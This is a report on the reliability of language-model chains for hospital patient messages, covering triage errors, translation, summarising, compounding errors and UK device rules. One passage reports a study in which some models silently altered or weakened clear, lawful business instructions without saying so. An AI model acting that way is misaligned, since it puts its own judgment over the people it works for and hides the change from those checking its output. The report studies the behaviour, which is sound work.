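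| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text, which two other models converted to a letter | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters only | 20.8% |

The figure makes most of the free-text "misses" look more alarming than they were. The models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The converting models scored this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Such conditional advice may be sensible for someone chatting with an assistant.

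It is much less useful to a hospital agent, which has to put the message in one queue. If one component writes a careful assessment and another converts it into an urgency level, the condition can be lost. Asking for the level directly may not solve this. In an earlier test by the same team on a single asthma case, three of five models chose the correct letter in 0% to 24% of attempts but recommended emergency care every time in free text. Hospitals should test a router in the exact format they will use.

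### Real messages are harder

Clinicians tend to write scenarios that contain the relevant facts in a sensible order. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead tested language models on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians reviewed each message without seeing any AI output and found hazards in 165 of them (8.25%), including heart symptoms, worsening drug use and problems in pregnancy. The researchers told the models to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt.

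| System | Hazards missed per 1,000 messages | Messages flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.0 | 143 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0 | 7 |
| Hand-written keyword rules | 77.5 | 21 |
| Simple statistical classifier, tuned to miss little | 12.0 | 729 |
| Flag if at least two of 13 systems do | 5.0 | 878 |

The models did far better on 41 cases scripted by physicians than on real messages. Claude's sensitivity was 81.5% on the scripted cases and 29.7% on the real messages, and GPT-5.5's was 85.2% and 32.1%. When the researchers also showed each model eight similar messages with the correct labels, Claude and GPT-5.5 found every hazard in the scripted cases but fewer hazards in the real messages than they had without the examples. A hospital that tested its router only on scripted cases would badly overestimate the router's safety.

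No system or combination reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity, the level the researchers had set for use without a physician. The options in the last two rows of the table look safer mainly because they send most messages to a clinician. The tuned classifier caught 85.5% of hazards, but staff would have to read 729 of every 1,000 messages. That is still a real gain over picking 729 at random, which would catch about 73%.

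*MATRI* (2026) reports more encouraging multilingual results for a maternal health assistant, tested on 150 cases each in English, Hindi and Assamese. The assistant escalated 131 of 135 immediate emergencies (97.0%) and 108 of 135 cases that needed care the same day (80.0%). It also wrongly escalated 24 of the 180 cases that did not need it. Of the cases that needed escalation, it caught 91.1% in English, 88.9% in Hindi and 85.6% in Assamese. These differences are much smaller than those between languages in the translation studies. The assistant was better at noticing a problem than at judging its urgency, and it escalated 14 of the immediate emergencies at too low a level of urgency.

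Real multilingual messages again produced weaker results. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal health organisation in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. The models labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or insufficient information. The four best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3, recognised about two thirds of emergencies on average. The share was similar for English (68.1%), Indian languages and Nepali in their own scripts (66.8%), and the same languages in Latin letters (65.4%), which is how many people type them.

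The two scripts differed in the other errors. The models labelled 25.2% of non-emergency messages written in Latin letters as insufficient information, compared with 12.8% of those in native script. For emergencies, the figures were 19.4% in Latin letters and 11.9% in native script. Whether those emergencies count as missed depends on how quickly someone reads messages with that label.

### How wording changes the decision

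A safe router would assign the same urgency to patients with the same symptoms, however they describe them. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this. They changed each of 61 cancer cases with patient questions and 147 Reddit health posts in nine ways meant to preserve the clinical facts. Five changes were mechanical: typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all lower case and all capitals. For the other four, a language model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the tone more hesitant, or made it more "colorful" (dramatic).

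GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered three questions about each version, namely whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get a resource such as a lab test. A language model's answers vary even when the input stays the same, so the researchers counted only the change beyond that variation.

On average, the advice about managing at home changed in an extra 7.3% of cases. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 12.9%. The paper's measure counts changes in both directions, but MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to stay at home. The share of cases in which the advice moved towards staying at home rose by 4.6 percentage points, and the share in which that move was wrong, judged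 against clinicians' answers, rose by 4.1 points. Overall accuracy did not change, so a hospital could not have detected these changes by tracking accuracy alone.

The dramatic rewrites are the weaker part of this evidence, because the model that wrote them may have changed the clinical details as well as the tone. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had this problem when they used a language model to rewrite their 60 scenarios in a patient's voice. They told it not to add or remove facts, but a physician found that 8 of the 60 rewrites had changed the urgency or content, and 4 of those 8 had softened the signs of urgency.

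The mechanical changes do not have this weakness, because putting a message in lower case cannot alter its medical content. Yet lower case moved advice towards staying at home in an extra 5.2% of cases, and extra spaces did so in an extra 3.6%. Typos changed the advice about as often as other edits but did not clearly push it towards less care. The researchers used typos and extra spaces partly to imitate patients with limited English. The effects also differed by gender, and after most of the changes the models wrongly advised women against a visit more often than men.

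A small language model, Llama-3-8B, extracted the recommendation from each answer. All four models tested are now old. Newer models may be steadier, but Basu and colleagues found that performance fell on real messages, which suggests that the problem remains. Human clinicians seem less sensitive to style. In follow-up work that MIT News mentions, the same changes did not affect their accuracy.

If putting a message in lower case can change a decision, so can translating it, which replaces every word, or simplifying it, which removes detail. These changes can make decisions better or worse. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the messages into English before triage, then scored the labels with weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 100.

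| Messages | Model doing the triage | Score on the original | Score on the English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | GPT-4o | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Native script | Qwen3-80B | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| Latin letters | GPT-4o | 75.9 | 78.9 |
| Latin letters | Qwen3-80B | 70.5 | 77.1 |

Translating the messages helped when the original was hard for the model to read and made results slightly worse otherwise. Converting them from Latin letters back to native script helped slightly more than translation. These averages do not show how many individual patients received a different label after translation.

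### Limiting what the router can do

One response is to route from both the patient's original message and the translation, and to act on the more urgent result. If each reading missed 10% of emergencies and the misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. If each also wrongly flagged 10% of routine messages, and those errors were unrelated, together they would wrongly flag 19%. In practice the misses are often related. When Basu and colleagues flagged every message that either Claude or Gemini had flagged, they caught no more hazards than with Claude alone.

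A second reading also helps little if the model reads the language badly. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes a test in which a small version of Llama 3.2 read the same report of a major gas leak in several languages. It rated the leak critical in English, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. The model has only about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and machine translation may have weakened some versions of the report. Still, hospitals and aid agencies that run small models on their own computers should test each language before trusting a model's reading of the source text.

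Another safeguard is to limit the system to a closed list of destinations that staff have approved, so that it cannot invent a queue that nobody reads. Pirmoradi, Momeni and colleagues (2026), in *Scriptorium*, describe a low-stakes example, a library search tool in which a language model passes each request to one of seven specialised assistants. The model also outputs a confidence score. If the score is below 0.7, the tool shows the user the list of assistants to choose from. If the model call fails, the tool uses simple keyword matching instead.

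A hospital could copy the list, but it should be wary of the fallback and send failed calls to a person. A wrong choice in the library wastes a minute of a researcher's time, whereas the keyword rules in the Medicaid study caught only 10 of 165 hazards. Some messages will fit none of the options on a closed list, so one destination has to be a person who reads them. The results from India suggest that people who type in Latin letters would be sent to this person more often, and would wait longer if the person were slow.

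The raise-only rule lets the system increase a case's urgency but never reduce it:

Final urgency = the highest of (starting urgency, router's rating, any hard trigger)

A message's starting urgency is whatever it would have had without the agent, such as its place in a queue that a nurse reads in order of arrival. The rule also has to cover topic labels, because moving the blood-thinner message from the nurse's queue to the appointments desk lowers its urgency in practice. The agent may therefore add the desk as a recipient but may not remove the nurse.

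Under this rule, the agent can never take a message off a nurse's list, so staff lose the time it could save by clearing routine messages, which is a large part of its appeal. The rule's protection is also incomplete, because when the agent moves some messages up, the rest wait longer, including any emergency it has missed. If it flags 729 messages in 1,000, the flag gives nurses little help in deciding which to read first. A maximum waiting time for unflagged messages would limit the harm from missed emergencies.

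Finally, the system can ask when it is unsure. Many models already do this, and 37% of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected contained a direct question to the patient. But a router that asks only when its confidence is low won't ask when it is confidently wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in every one. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings, so no threshold on that scale would have separated the errors from the correct answers.

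Questions also take time, and in a multilingual service both the question and the reply need translating. The woman with black stool may be too ill to answer, so the agent should send the nurse her message first and ask its question while the woman waits. It is still unclear how much such questions would improve routing, because most triage tests, including the Medicaid study, give the system a single message and score its first response. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important experiment missing from this research is a test in which models can ask questions and receive scripted answers.

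## How errors build up when tasks are chained

A hospital that knows how accurate each step of a chain is may still not know how accurate the whole chain will be, because that also depends on whether the steps fail on the same messages and on what each step does with faulty text from the step before.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a chain has five steps and each is right 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, a mistake in the translation makes a mistake in the summary neither more nor less likely. The share of cases with no error at any step is then

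0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

When five steps are each correct on 98% of cases and fail independently, about one case in ten contains at least one error. If all five steps fail on the same 2% of cases, 98% of cases are still error-free. If no two steps fail on the same case, the error rates add up to 10%, leaving 90% of cases error-free.

| Accuracy of each of five steps | Error-free cases if the same cases always fail | If failures are independent | If no two failures coincide |
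|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 90.4% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 77.4% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 59.0% | 50% |

With accurate steps, independence is nearly as bad as the worst case, because two rare failures seldom fall on the same message anyway.

In practice, steps differ in accuracy, and a chain can't have a larger share of error-free cases than its least accurate step. In the Seattle study, 41% of the short sections that the machine translated into Vietnamese contained a clinically significant error. If a translation step had that error rate and the four other steps were each right 98% of the time, at most 59% of cases would be free of error, or 54% if the failures were independent. Making the four other steps perfect would raise that 54% only to 59%.

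Errors overlap when the same message is hard for every step. A long message with three symptoms and an unusual drug name is hard to translate, summarise and route. If one model does all the work, a gap in its knowledge can also cause an error at each step. Overlap leaves more cases free of error, but it concentrates the errors on fewer people. If the hard messages come mostly from patients with several illnesses, most of the errors will affect those patients.

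A chain can also do worse than 90% if its developers measured the 98% on cleaner text than the chain supplies. A summariser that does well on notes by English-speaking nurses may do worse on machine-translated messages, even accurate ones. Developers therefore need to measure each step's accuracy on the text that the earlier steps produce, and multiply those figures.

### When a later step repairs, hides or worsens an error

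An error at an early step does not always spoil the result. Suppose the agent mistranslates "Thursday" as "Tuesday" in the message from the woman on a blood thinner. The summary for the nurse leaves out the woman's question about the blood test, and the wrong day with it, so the nurse still gets the right message.

Let *r* be the chance that a step produces a correct output from a faulty input. If each step is right 98% of the time when its input is correct, then

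Share right after a step = 0.98 × share right before it + *r* × share wrong before it

After five steps, 90.4% of outputs are right if *r* is zero, 92.1% if it is 10%, and 96.3% if it is 50%. So the repair rate can matter as much as the accuracy of each step, but developers rarely measure it.

The Vietnamese word *phân* can mean either stool or fertiliser. Suppose the agent picks the wrong meaning and the English translation reads, "My fertiliser has turned black." A good summariser might infer from the blood thinner and the double dose that she means her stool, and correct the error. It might instead drop the sentence as irrelevant and write, "On a blood thinner, double dose taken." That hides the error, because the nurse would have questioned the word "fertiliser" but has no reason to question this summary. Or it might write, "Question about gardening and Thursday's blood test," which makes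 the error worse, since the router could then send the message to the appointments desk.

Repair is possible only if the faulty text still contains a clue. "Fertiliser" is a clue of sorts, but a missing sentence leaves none.

### Translating and simplifying, in one prompt or two

The simplest chain has two steps. In April 2026, Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *Translate or Simplify First*, compared five ways of turning difficult English sentences into simple French ones, or French into English:

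- The model does both tasks at once, from a joint prompt that asks it to simplify the text in the other language.
- A single prompt tells the model to translate first and then simplify.
- A single prompt tells it to simplify first and then translate.
- One prompt asks for a translation, and a second prompt asks the model to simplify that translation.
- One prompt asks for a simplified text, and a second prompt asks the model to translate it.

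In the last two, the second prompt does not include the original sentence. The researchers tested nine models on five sets of sentences, three from Wikipedia and two medical. Their main results cover GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek.

The joint prompt was the most faithful by most measures. It had the highest BLEU score, which counts the short word sequences an output shares with a reference text, in 21 of 25 combinations of model and sentence set. Five French-speaking students also compared GPT-3.5 outputs with the originals and rated how much information was missing, from 1 (least) to 5. The joint prompt averaged between 1.02 and 1.20, depending on the sentences, while the other strategies averaged as high as 1.74.

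But the joint prompt also produced the hardest outputs to read in 18 of the 25 combinations, while one of the two translate-first strategies produced the easiest in 23. On one of the medical sets, GPT-4o mini averaged 29.7 words per sentence with the joint prompt and 22.1 when a single prompt told it to translate and then simplify.

The joint prompt's lead in BLEU is less reliable than it looks, because Google Translate produced the reference texts for four of the five sets. On the fifth, which has human references, the joint prompt scored highest with only three of the five models.

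Dahan and colleagues then looked for errors in 500 outputs from GPT-3.5, 100 for each strategy, all translated from French into English. This time the joint prompt did worst.

| Strategy | Unsupported addition | Failure to simplify | Reversed or changed meaning | Error passed on from the first step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks at once | 14 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| Translate, then simplify, one prompt | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
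| Simplify, then translate, one prompt | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Translate, then simplify, two prompts | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Simplify, then translate, two prompts | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The fidelity scores and the error counts conflict mostly because they measure different things. An output that is translated but not simplified counts as an error in the table, even though it is perfectly faithful. The annotators also compared the outputs with the reference simplifications, not the French originals, so a detail that the model kept but the reference left out could count as an addition.

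The table also has no column for missing information, the category in which the students found the joint prompt best. Leaving aside additions and failures to simplify, the joint prompt has four errors of meaning and the other strategies have one or two each. These numbers are too small to rank the strategies.

As with the rewritten drug guidelines, a high fidelity score does not rule out a dangerous error. One output from the joint prompt changed advice about treating pneumonia into advice about treating a urinary tract infection.

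Only the two-prompt strategies carried errors from the first step into the second. In one case, the French original reported that only a few studies used the evaluation criteria that interested its authors. The final English text stated that the authors "were not interested in the evaluation criteria of two of the studies". The translation step introduced the mistake, and the simplification step worked from the faulty translation without access to the French.

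The contrast between one prompt and two depends partly on how errors are defined. If a model makes a mistake early in a single response and builds on it, the annotators would see only the final result and count it as a change of meaning. Using two prompts makes the intermediate error visible and so easier to find.

Giving the second step the original text as well did not remove the errors carried over from the first step when the researchers tested it. They used GPT-4o mini because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. They kept each first-step output fixed and ran the second step twice, once as before and once with the French original and an instruction to preserve its meaning. Seven of the 200 outputs from the ordinary version contained an error from the first step, and all seven errors remained when the model had the original.

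In one case, the first step changed *rampé* ("crawled") to *ramé* ("rowed"), and the second step translated it as "rowed" even though it had access to the original. The second step did sometimes use the original to restore details that the first had dropped, such as a confidence interval or a note of caution. The model seems to have used the original to fill gaps but not to check the first step's output for errors.

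With only seven errors, the true repair rate could be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model, and the prompt did not include an instruction to compare the two texts and list the differences. A stronger model with that instruction might do much better.

The two-step result is most relevant to the end of the hospital chain, where the agent drafts a plain-language reply in English and then translates it into Vietnamese. Six of the seven errors arose when the model simplified first and translated second, as the agent does here. However, the model was simplifying French, and most models are better at English.

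Extending the result to all six steps gives a rough estimate at best. If each of the five hand-overs between steps passed on an error in 3.5% of sentences, as in the GPT-4o mini test, and the errors were independent, about one sentence in six would contain at least one error. English and French are closely related and have plenty of training data, which makes this estimate optimistic, but the models tested were weaker than those a hospital would choose today.

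### Passing the work through English

Developers often build agents with software kits that pass notes between components in English, even when the user writes in another language. *Translating the Translator* (Agrawal, Feng and Leung, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance. In its September study, a small multilingual model, Aya-23-8B, answered 300 questions about short passages in each of four languages, under three arrangements.

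In the first setup, a single agent read the passage and answered. In the second, one agent extracted the relevant facts and another answered from those facts alone, all in the user's language. In the third, the model translated the same extracted facts into English, answered in English and translated the answer back.

| Language | One agent: correct answers | Two agents, same language | Two agents, through English | Lost by going through English |
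|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.7% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 13.0 points |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 43.0% | 26.3% | 16.7 points |
| Chinese | 62.7% | 51.0% | 23.3% | 27.7 points |
| Hindi | 57.0% | 44.3% | 13.7% | 30.6 points |

The drop of 8 to 13 points between the first two columns occurs because the second agent receives only what the first one extracted, just as the router in the hospital chain receives only the summary. No translation is involved at this stage. Going through English then causes a further drop, larger than the one from the hand-over, in every language. In Hindi, the English route turned 106 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 14.

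Agrawal and colleagues examined 20 of the failures by hand. In one, a later step both worsened an error and hid it. The model mistranslated the name of an American football player, Kony Ealy, as "Be Like Eli", and the answering agent then gave the name of a more famous player, Eli Manning. A reader would have questioned "Be Like Eli", but "Eli Manning" is a plausible answer to a question about football.

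The scoring exaggerates some of the losses. An answer had to match the expected wording, so "Sierra Highway" for "Sierra Freeway" counted as a failure, as would a name spelled differently after being translated back from English. On a second score that gives credit for shared words, the loss in Chinese falls from 27.7 points to 18.1. The loss in Hindi hardly changes, at 27.9, which suggests that most of the Hindi answers marked as failures really were wrong.

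The researchers suspect that the first translation causes most of the loss in accuracy. In runs that ended with a correct answer, the extracted facts in English scored an average of 84 out of 100 for similarity to the expected answer, compared with 57 in runs that failed. But this measure compares a list of facts with an answer of a few words, so a long list scores badly even if the translation is perfect. The final translation back into the user's language could cause much of the loss.

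This experiment is the closest one here to the hospital chain, because the system summarizes a text, translates it into English, acts on it and switches back to the user's language. Its numbers probably transfer poorly, because the researchers used a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and it answered fewer than two thirds of the questions correctly even as a single agent.

Khullar and colleagues found that translating patients' messages into English before triage hardly reduced larger models' performance and sometimes improved it. Choosing one of three labels is also less error-prone than reproducing an exact name. A hospital with a strong model should therefore expect a loss smaller than 30 points, although the loss may still be greatest for the languages furthest from English.

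### Twenty edits to one document

Longer chains are hard to evaluate because someone has to write the correct result for every step. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this with a round-trip method. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, gives a model a document and a reversible edit to make. For example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it is given those files and told to merge them into one list in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference is an error.

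Researchers at Microsoft built 310 test cases from real documents in 52 fields, from recipes and accounts to crystallography. They ran each of 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits, and wrote a separate scoring program for every field. The recipe program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but penalises a change to 800 g.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 6 edits | After 20 edits |
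|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 91.4 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 85.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 83.0 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 71.6 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 23.9 | 14.7 |

The top three models in the table corrupted about 25% of document content on average after 20 edits. After six edits, about the length of the hospital chain, they had lost between 9% and 15%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but more than 11 points apart after six, so a test of one or two steps can be a poor guide to performance over a longer chain.

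At least 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops of at least 10 points in one round trip, which Laban and colleagues call critical failures. Between these failures, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly, although the averages look like slow decay.

These results also allow a rough check of calculations that assume independent failures. The third column shows the share of documents that would have a critical failure after six edits if failures were independent and every round trip were as likely to fail as the first.

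| Model | Documents with a critical failure after 2 edits | Expected after 6 edits if failures were independent | Observed after 6 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 18.3% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 35.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 36.2% | 30.1% |

If the same documents always failed, the figures would have stayed where they were after two edits. The observed figures fall between that case and full independence, but closer to independence, so differences in difficulty between documents explain only part of the pattern. A hospital with no data on its own chain would do better to plan for independent errors than to count on errors falling in the same documents.

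The variety of tasks matters too. When GPT-5.4 repeated one edit and its reversal ten times, it kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% on the same documents when the edits varied. The varied edits are closer to the work of a language agent, whose steps all differ. Four of the models lost about six points more on average when they were given tools to read files, write files and run code.

The type of damage changed as models improved. Weak models mostly deleted content, whereas deletions accounted for only about a quarter of the loss for the two Claude models. The rest of their loss came from content that was still there but wrong, which can't be detected from the document's length.

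Some differences between DELEGATE-52 and the hospital chain make errors build up faster, and others make them build up more slowly. Most DELEGATE-52 documents are far longer than a patient's message, and scores are much lower on longer documents. After six edits, GPT-5.4 scored 96.1 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) but 83.0 on documents of 10,000 tokens, which is closer to the length of a long asylum interview transcript.

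However, the method works only for edits that a model can reverse, so it leaves out summarising and simplifying, where much of the risk in a language chain lies. It also cannot show which half of a round trip went wrong. The scores may be slightly too high, because an AI judge found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one edit in six, and an incomplete edit is easier to undo.

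Microsoft Research's follow-up in May, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), describes the benchmark as a stress test of delegation with little human checking between steps. It says production systems can reduce such losses with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, but it depends on how good the verification is. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge how well documents matched, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the exact scores on the harder cases.

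Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models. They would probably be higher, since OpenAI's models went from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Other benchmarks suggest that the problem persists. The agents in *DocOps* (July 2026), a benchmark of edits to office documents, did substantially worse on tasks where one step depended on another.

Newer models can also change a text on purpose. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business instructions each, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 altered or weakened the instruction without mentioning it in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the 13 other models combined. Each test had only one step, but in a chain the next component would receive the altered draft with no sign that it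 differed from the request.

### The same text translated a hundred times

The longest chains are in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which is modelled on the children's game where players whisper a message from one to the next. Small models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translated English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked how many of the facts in each version agreed with the original.

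One passage reported that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The passage was repeatedly translated into Thai and back. After two rounds, the story had changed only slightly: the car was worth "up to" £50,000 and was damaged rather than written off. After ten rounds, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and the story included an explosion.

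The rate at which facts were lost depended heavily on the language. On news articles, Llama lost facts about twice as fast when translating through Vietnamese as through French, and more than four times as fast through Thai. Mistral lost them faster than Llama in every language. When Mohamed and colleagues mixed several languages and models in one chain, only 5% to 8% of the facts remained after ten rounds (30 to 50 translations).

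Errors did not always keep accumulating. In a test with Llama, French and 30 news articles, the researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature close to zero, the text lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed almost the same, probably because it now consisted of phrases that the model translates the same way each time. At the highest temperature, the text kept drifting. A prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change anything also slowed the loss.

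The hundred-round result is very weak evidence about a chain of five or six steps, which might translate only twice. The effects of language, temperature and prompt are more likely to apply to such a chain, although models of this size are much weaker than current leading systems. In the hospital chain, the second translation also starts from a new text, the English reply, so a mistake in the first translation reaches the woman with black stool only if it changed the instructions in that reply.

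## Which tasks can share one system

Each hand-over between components is another chance to lose information, as Agrawal and colleagues found when they replaced one agent with two, so splitting a chain does not always make it safer. A hospital therefore needs a good reason to separate two tasks, and the case for separation is much stronger for some pairs than for others.

### What combining tasks saves

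The most obvious benefit of combining tasks in one system is that it saves time, because every hand-off to an interpreter or a receptionist adds a wait. For the woman with black stool, that wait could last until the next working day.

Shared context helps too. A translator is more likely to translate *phân* as "stool" rather than "fertiliser" if its input shows that the patient takes a blood thinner than if it receives only a single sentence. Doing two tasks at once may also preserve detail, as the student raters found in the comparison by Dahan and colleagues.

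The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors in the UK, makes a similar case. It argues that tools which transcribe consultations will bring the most benefit when they connect to patient records and work as part of an agentic system, for example by helping clinicians order the right tests. It fears that hospitals will otherwise end up with many tools that do not work together.

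How much time a combined system saves depends on where the delay is. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that automating one step can leave the overall speed unchanged if the bottleneck is elsewhere. For example, combining translation and summarising will do little to shorten patients' waits if they are mostly waiting for the only nurse on duty.

### Five tests for a pair of tasks

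The following questions help decide whether two tasks can share a system. They are inferences from evidence on how each task fails, not an established standard. Nobody seems to have compared agents that meet these criteria with agents that don't.

- Does the second task need content that the first may remove? A good summary leaves things out. A router that reads only the summary can't act on a symptom that the summariser considered minor. Translation should remove nothing, so it is a safer first step, at least when it works.
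- Can someone check the result against its source? A translation, a simplified text or a summary has a source, even if few readers are in a position to use it. New advice has none, so a clinician can judge it only from medical knowledge.
- Does the combination turn text into a decision or an action? A clumsy summary on a nurse's screen is still only text, and she can ignore it. If the same summary determines the queue, it affects how long the patient waits before any nurse has read it.
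- Would one error defeat both the task and its check? Suppose a hard trigger searches the English translation for signs of bleeding. If the agent translates *phân* as "fertiliser", the translation is wrong and the trigger stays silent. A trigger that also searches the Vietnamese text for *phân đen*, "black stool", does not depend on the translation.
- Can anyone undo the result? Staff can delete a draft, but they can't recall a message that a patient has already acted on. Safin and Balta stress that this depends on the action itself and not on who approved it. A nurse's approval makes a bad reply less likely, but no easier to take back.

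The last test is easy to apply too generously. Misrouting a message can do irreversible harm, even though a receptionist can move the message to the right queue in a second. If the message is about someone who is bleeding, the hours it spent in the wrong queue have already harmed them.

### Applying the tests

The table applies these questions to six pairs. "Visible intermediate output" means the person who uses the final text can also see the text the first task produced.

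| Pair | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the language and translate | Combinable | The label removes nothing from the message, and staff can correct it and translate again in seconds. |
| Translate and simplify | Combinable with a visible intermediate output | Both tasks should preserve the meaning, but a softened warning could come from either. A clinician can find it only if there is a full version in a language the clinician reads. |
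| Translate and summarise | Combinable with a visible intermediate output | A summary may leave things out and a translation may not. Without the full translation, the reader can't tell a reasonable omission from an error. |
| Summarise and route | To be separated | The summary may drop the detail that makes the case urgent, and the router then turns that omission into a delay. |
| Simplify and advise | To be separated | Simplified text has a source to check it against, but new advice does not. |
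| Route and send | To be separated | Staff can still correct a wrong queue before anyone replies. Nobody can take back a wrong reply once the patient has followed it. |

When a system both translates and simplifies, the reason to have it produce a visible intermediate output is to make checking easier, since the evidence on accuracy is mixed. For the hospital's outgoing message, the intermediate output is the plain English reply. A nurse can check that reply against the hospital's guidance on bleeding, so someone who reads both languages only has to check the Vietnamese translation. If the model went straight from the guidance to simple Vietnamese, one bilingual person with clinical knowledge would have to check everything, and few hospitals have such a person on duty at night. For directions to the car park, a hospital could reasonably skip the intermediate version.

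One agent can summarise and route messages while keeping the two tasks separate. The router reads the original message and the full translation, while the summary goes to the nurse. This has almost no downside for a short portal message. A 10,000-word interview transcript is harder, because models make more errors on long documents and a summary may bring out something that the router would miss in the full text. In that case, the agent could also use the summary for routing, under the raise-only rule.

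In practice, simplifying is hard to separate from advising. Numan, a British digital health company, had planned for its AI health coach to explain customers' blood test results. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that clinicians, companies and regulators discussed this plan in February 2026 and thought the coach might become a medical device once it began to interpret a person's own results. They also found the existing rules unclear on whether telling someone they are anaemic differs from telling them their iron is low. The second wording stays closer to the laboratory's figure, but many patients would take the two to mean the same thing.

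A hospital can avoid much of this problem by having clinicians write the advice in advance. For the woman on a blood thinner, the agent would select the approved paragraph on black stool, which staff have already simplified and had translated into Vietnamese. The agent then writes nothing itself, though it could still choose the wrong paragraph and send her the advice for iron tablets. A nurse can check a choice between ten known paragraphs much faster than a new text.

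Safin and Balta, of the Munich research institute fortiss, describe a public organisation that combined three of these tasks in one agent. The agent summarises incoming letters, emails and receipts, chooses the responsible department and emails the item there. At first, an expert could approve each item before it went out. As the classifier improved, the designers dropped that step and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. They treated the emails as reversible because the person receiving them could notice a mistake.

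That is reasonable for receipts but weaker for anything urgent, since the recipient can't notice a mistake before opening the email. Once the wrong department has read personal details, the disclosure can't be undone. The design also has a check that can fail together with the task. One component writes a summary, and another uses it and the classifier's output to explain the choice of department. If the summary omits the decisive sentence, the explanation may be just as persuasive. Safin and Balta do not report how many items went to the wrong place.

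### The British line between a scribe and a medical device

Regulators also distinguish between tasks, although for their own purposes. In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. On 29 July 2026 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, applied this rule to "ambient voice" products, which listen to consultations and turn them into notes, letters and other documents. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) discusses nine examples, three of which show how adding a task can change a product's legal status.

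Example 2 is a scribe that summarises a conversation between a clinician and a patient. The clinician reviews and corrects the summary before it goes into the patient's record. The scribe adds no suggestions or information beyond what they discussed. It is not a medical device.

Example 6, a similar scribe, is a medical device because its maker designed and promotes an option for "generated insights", which suggests diagnoses, follow-up or treatment. The maker states that the product only summarises, and users see an on-screen warning that insights do not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. However, the MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

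Example 8 is an agent that saves its transcript to the record without a clinician's review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. It too is a medical device, because it makes diagnostic or treatment decisions that a clinician would otherwise make or oversee.

These results fit the table fairly well. The clinician in Example 2 was in the room and can check the summary against memory. The insights in Example 6 are new content with no source, and combining simplification with advice has the same problem. In Example 8, the system turns text into action without a person in between.

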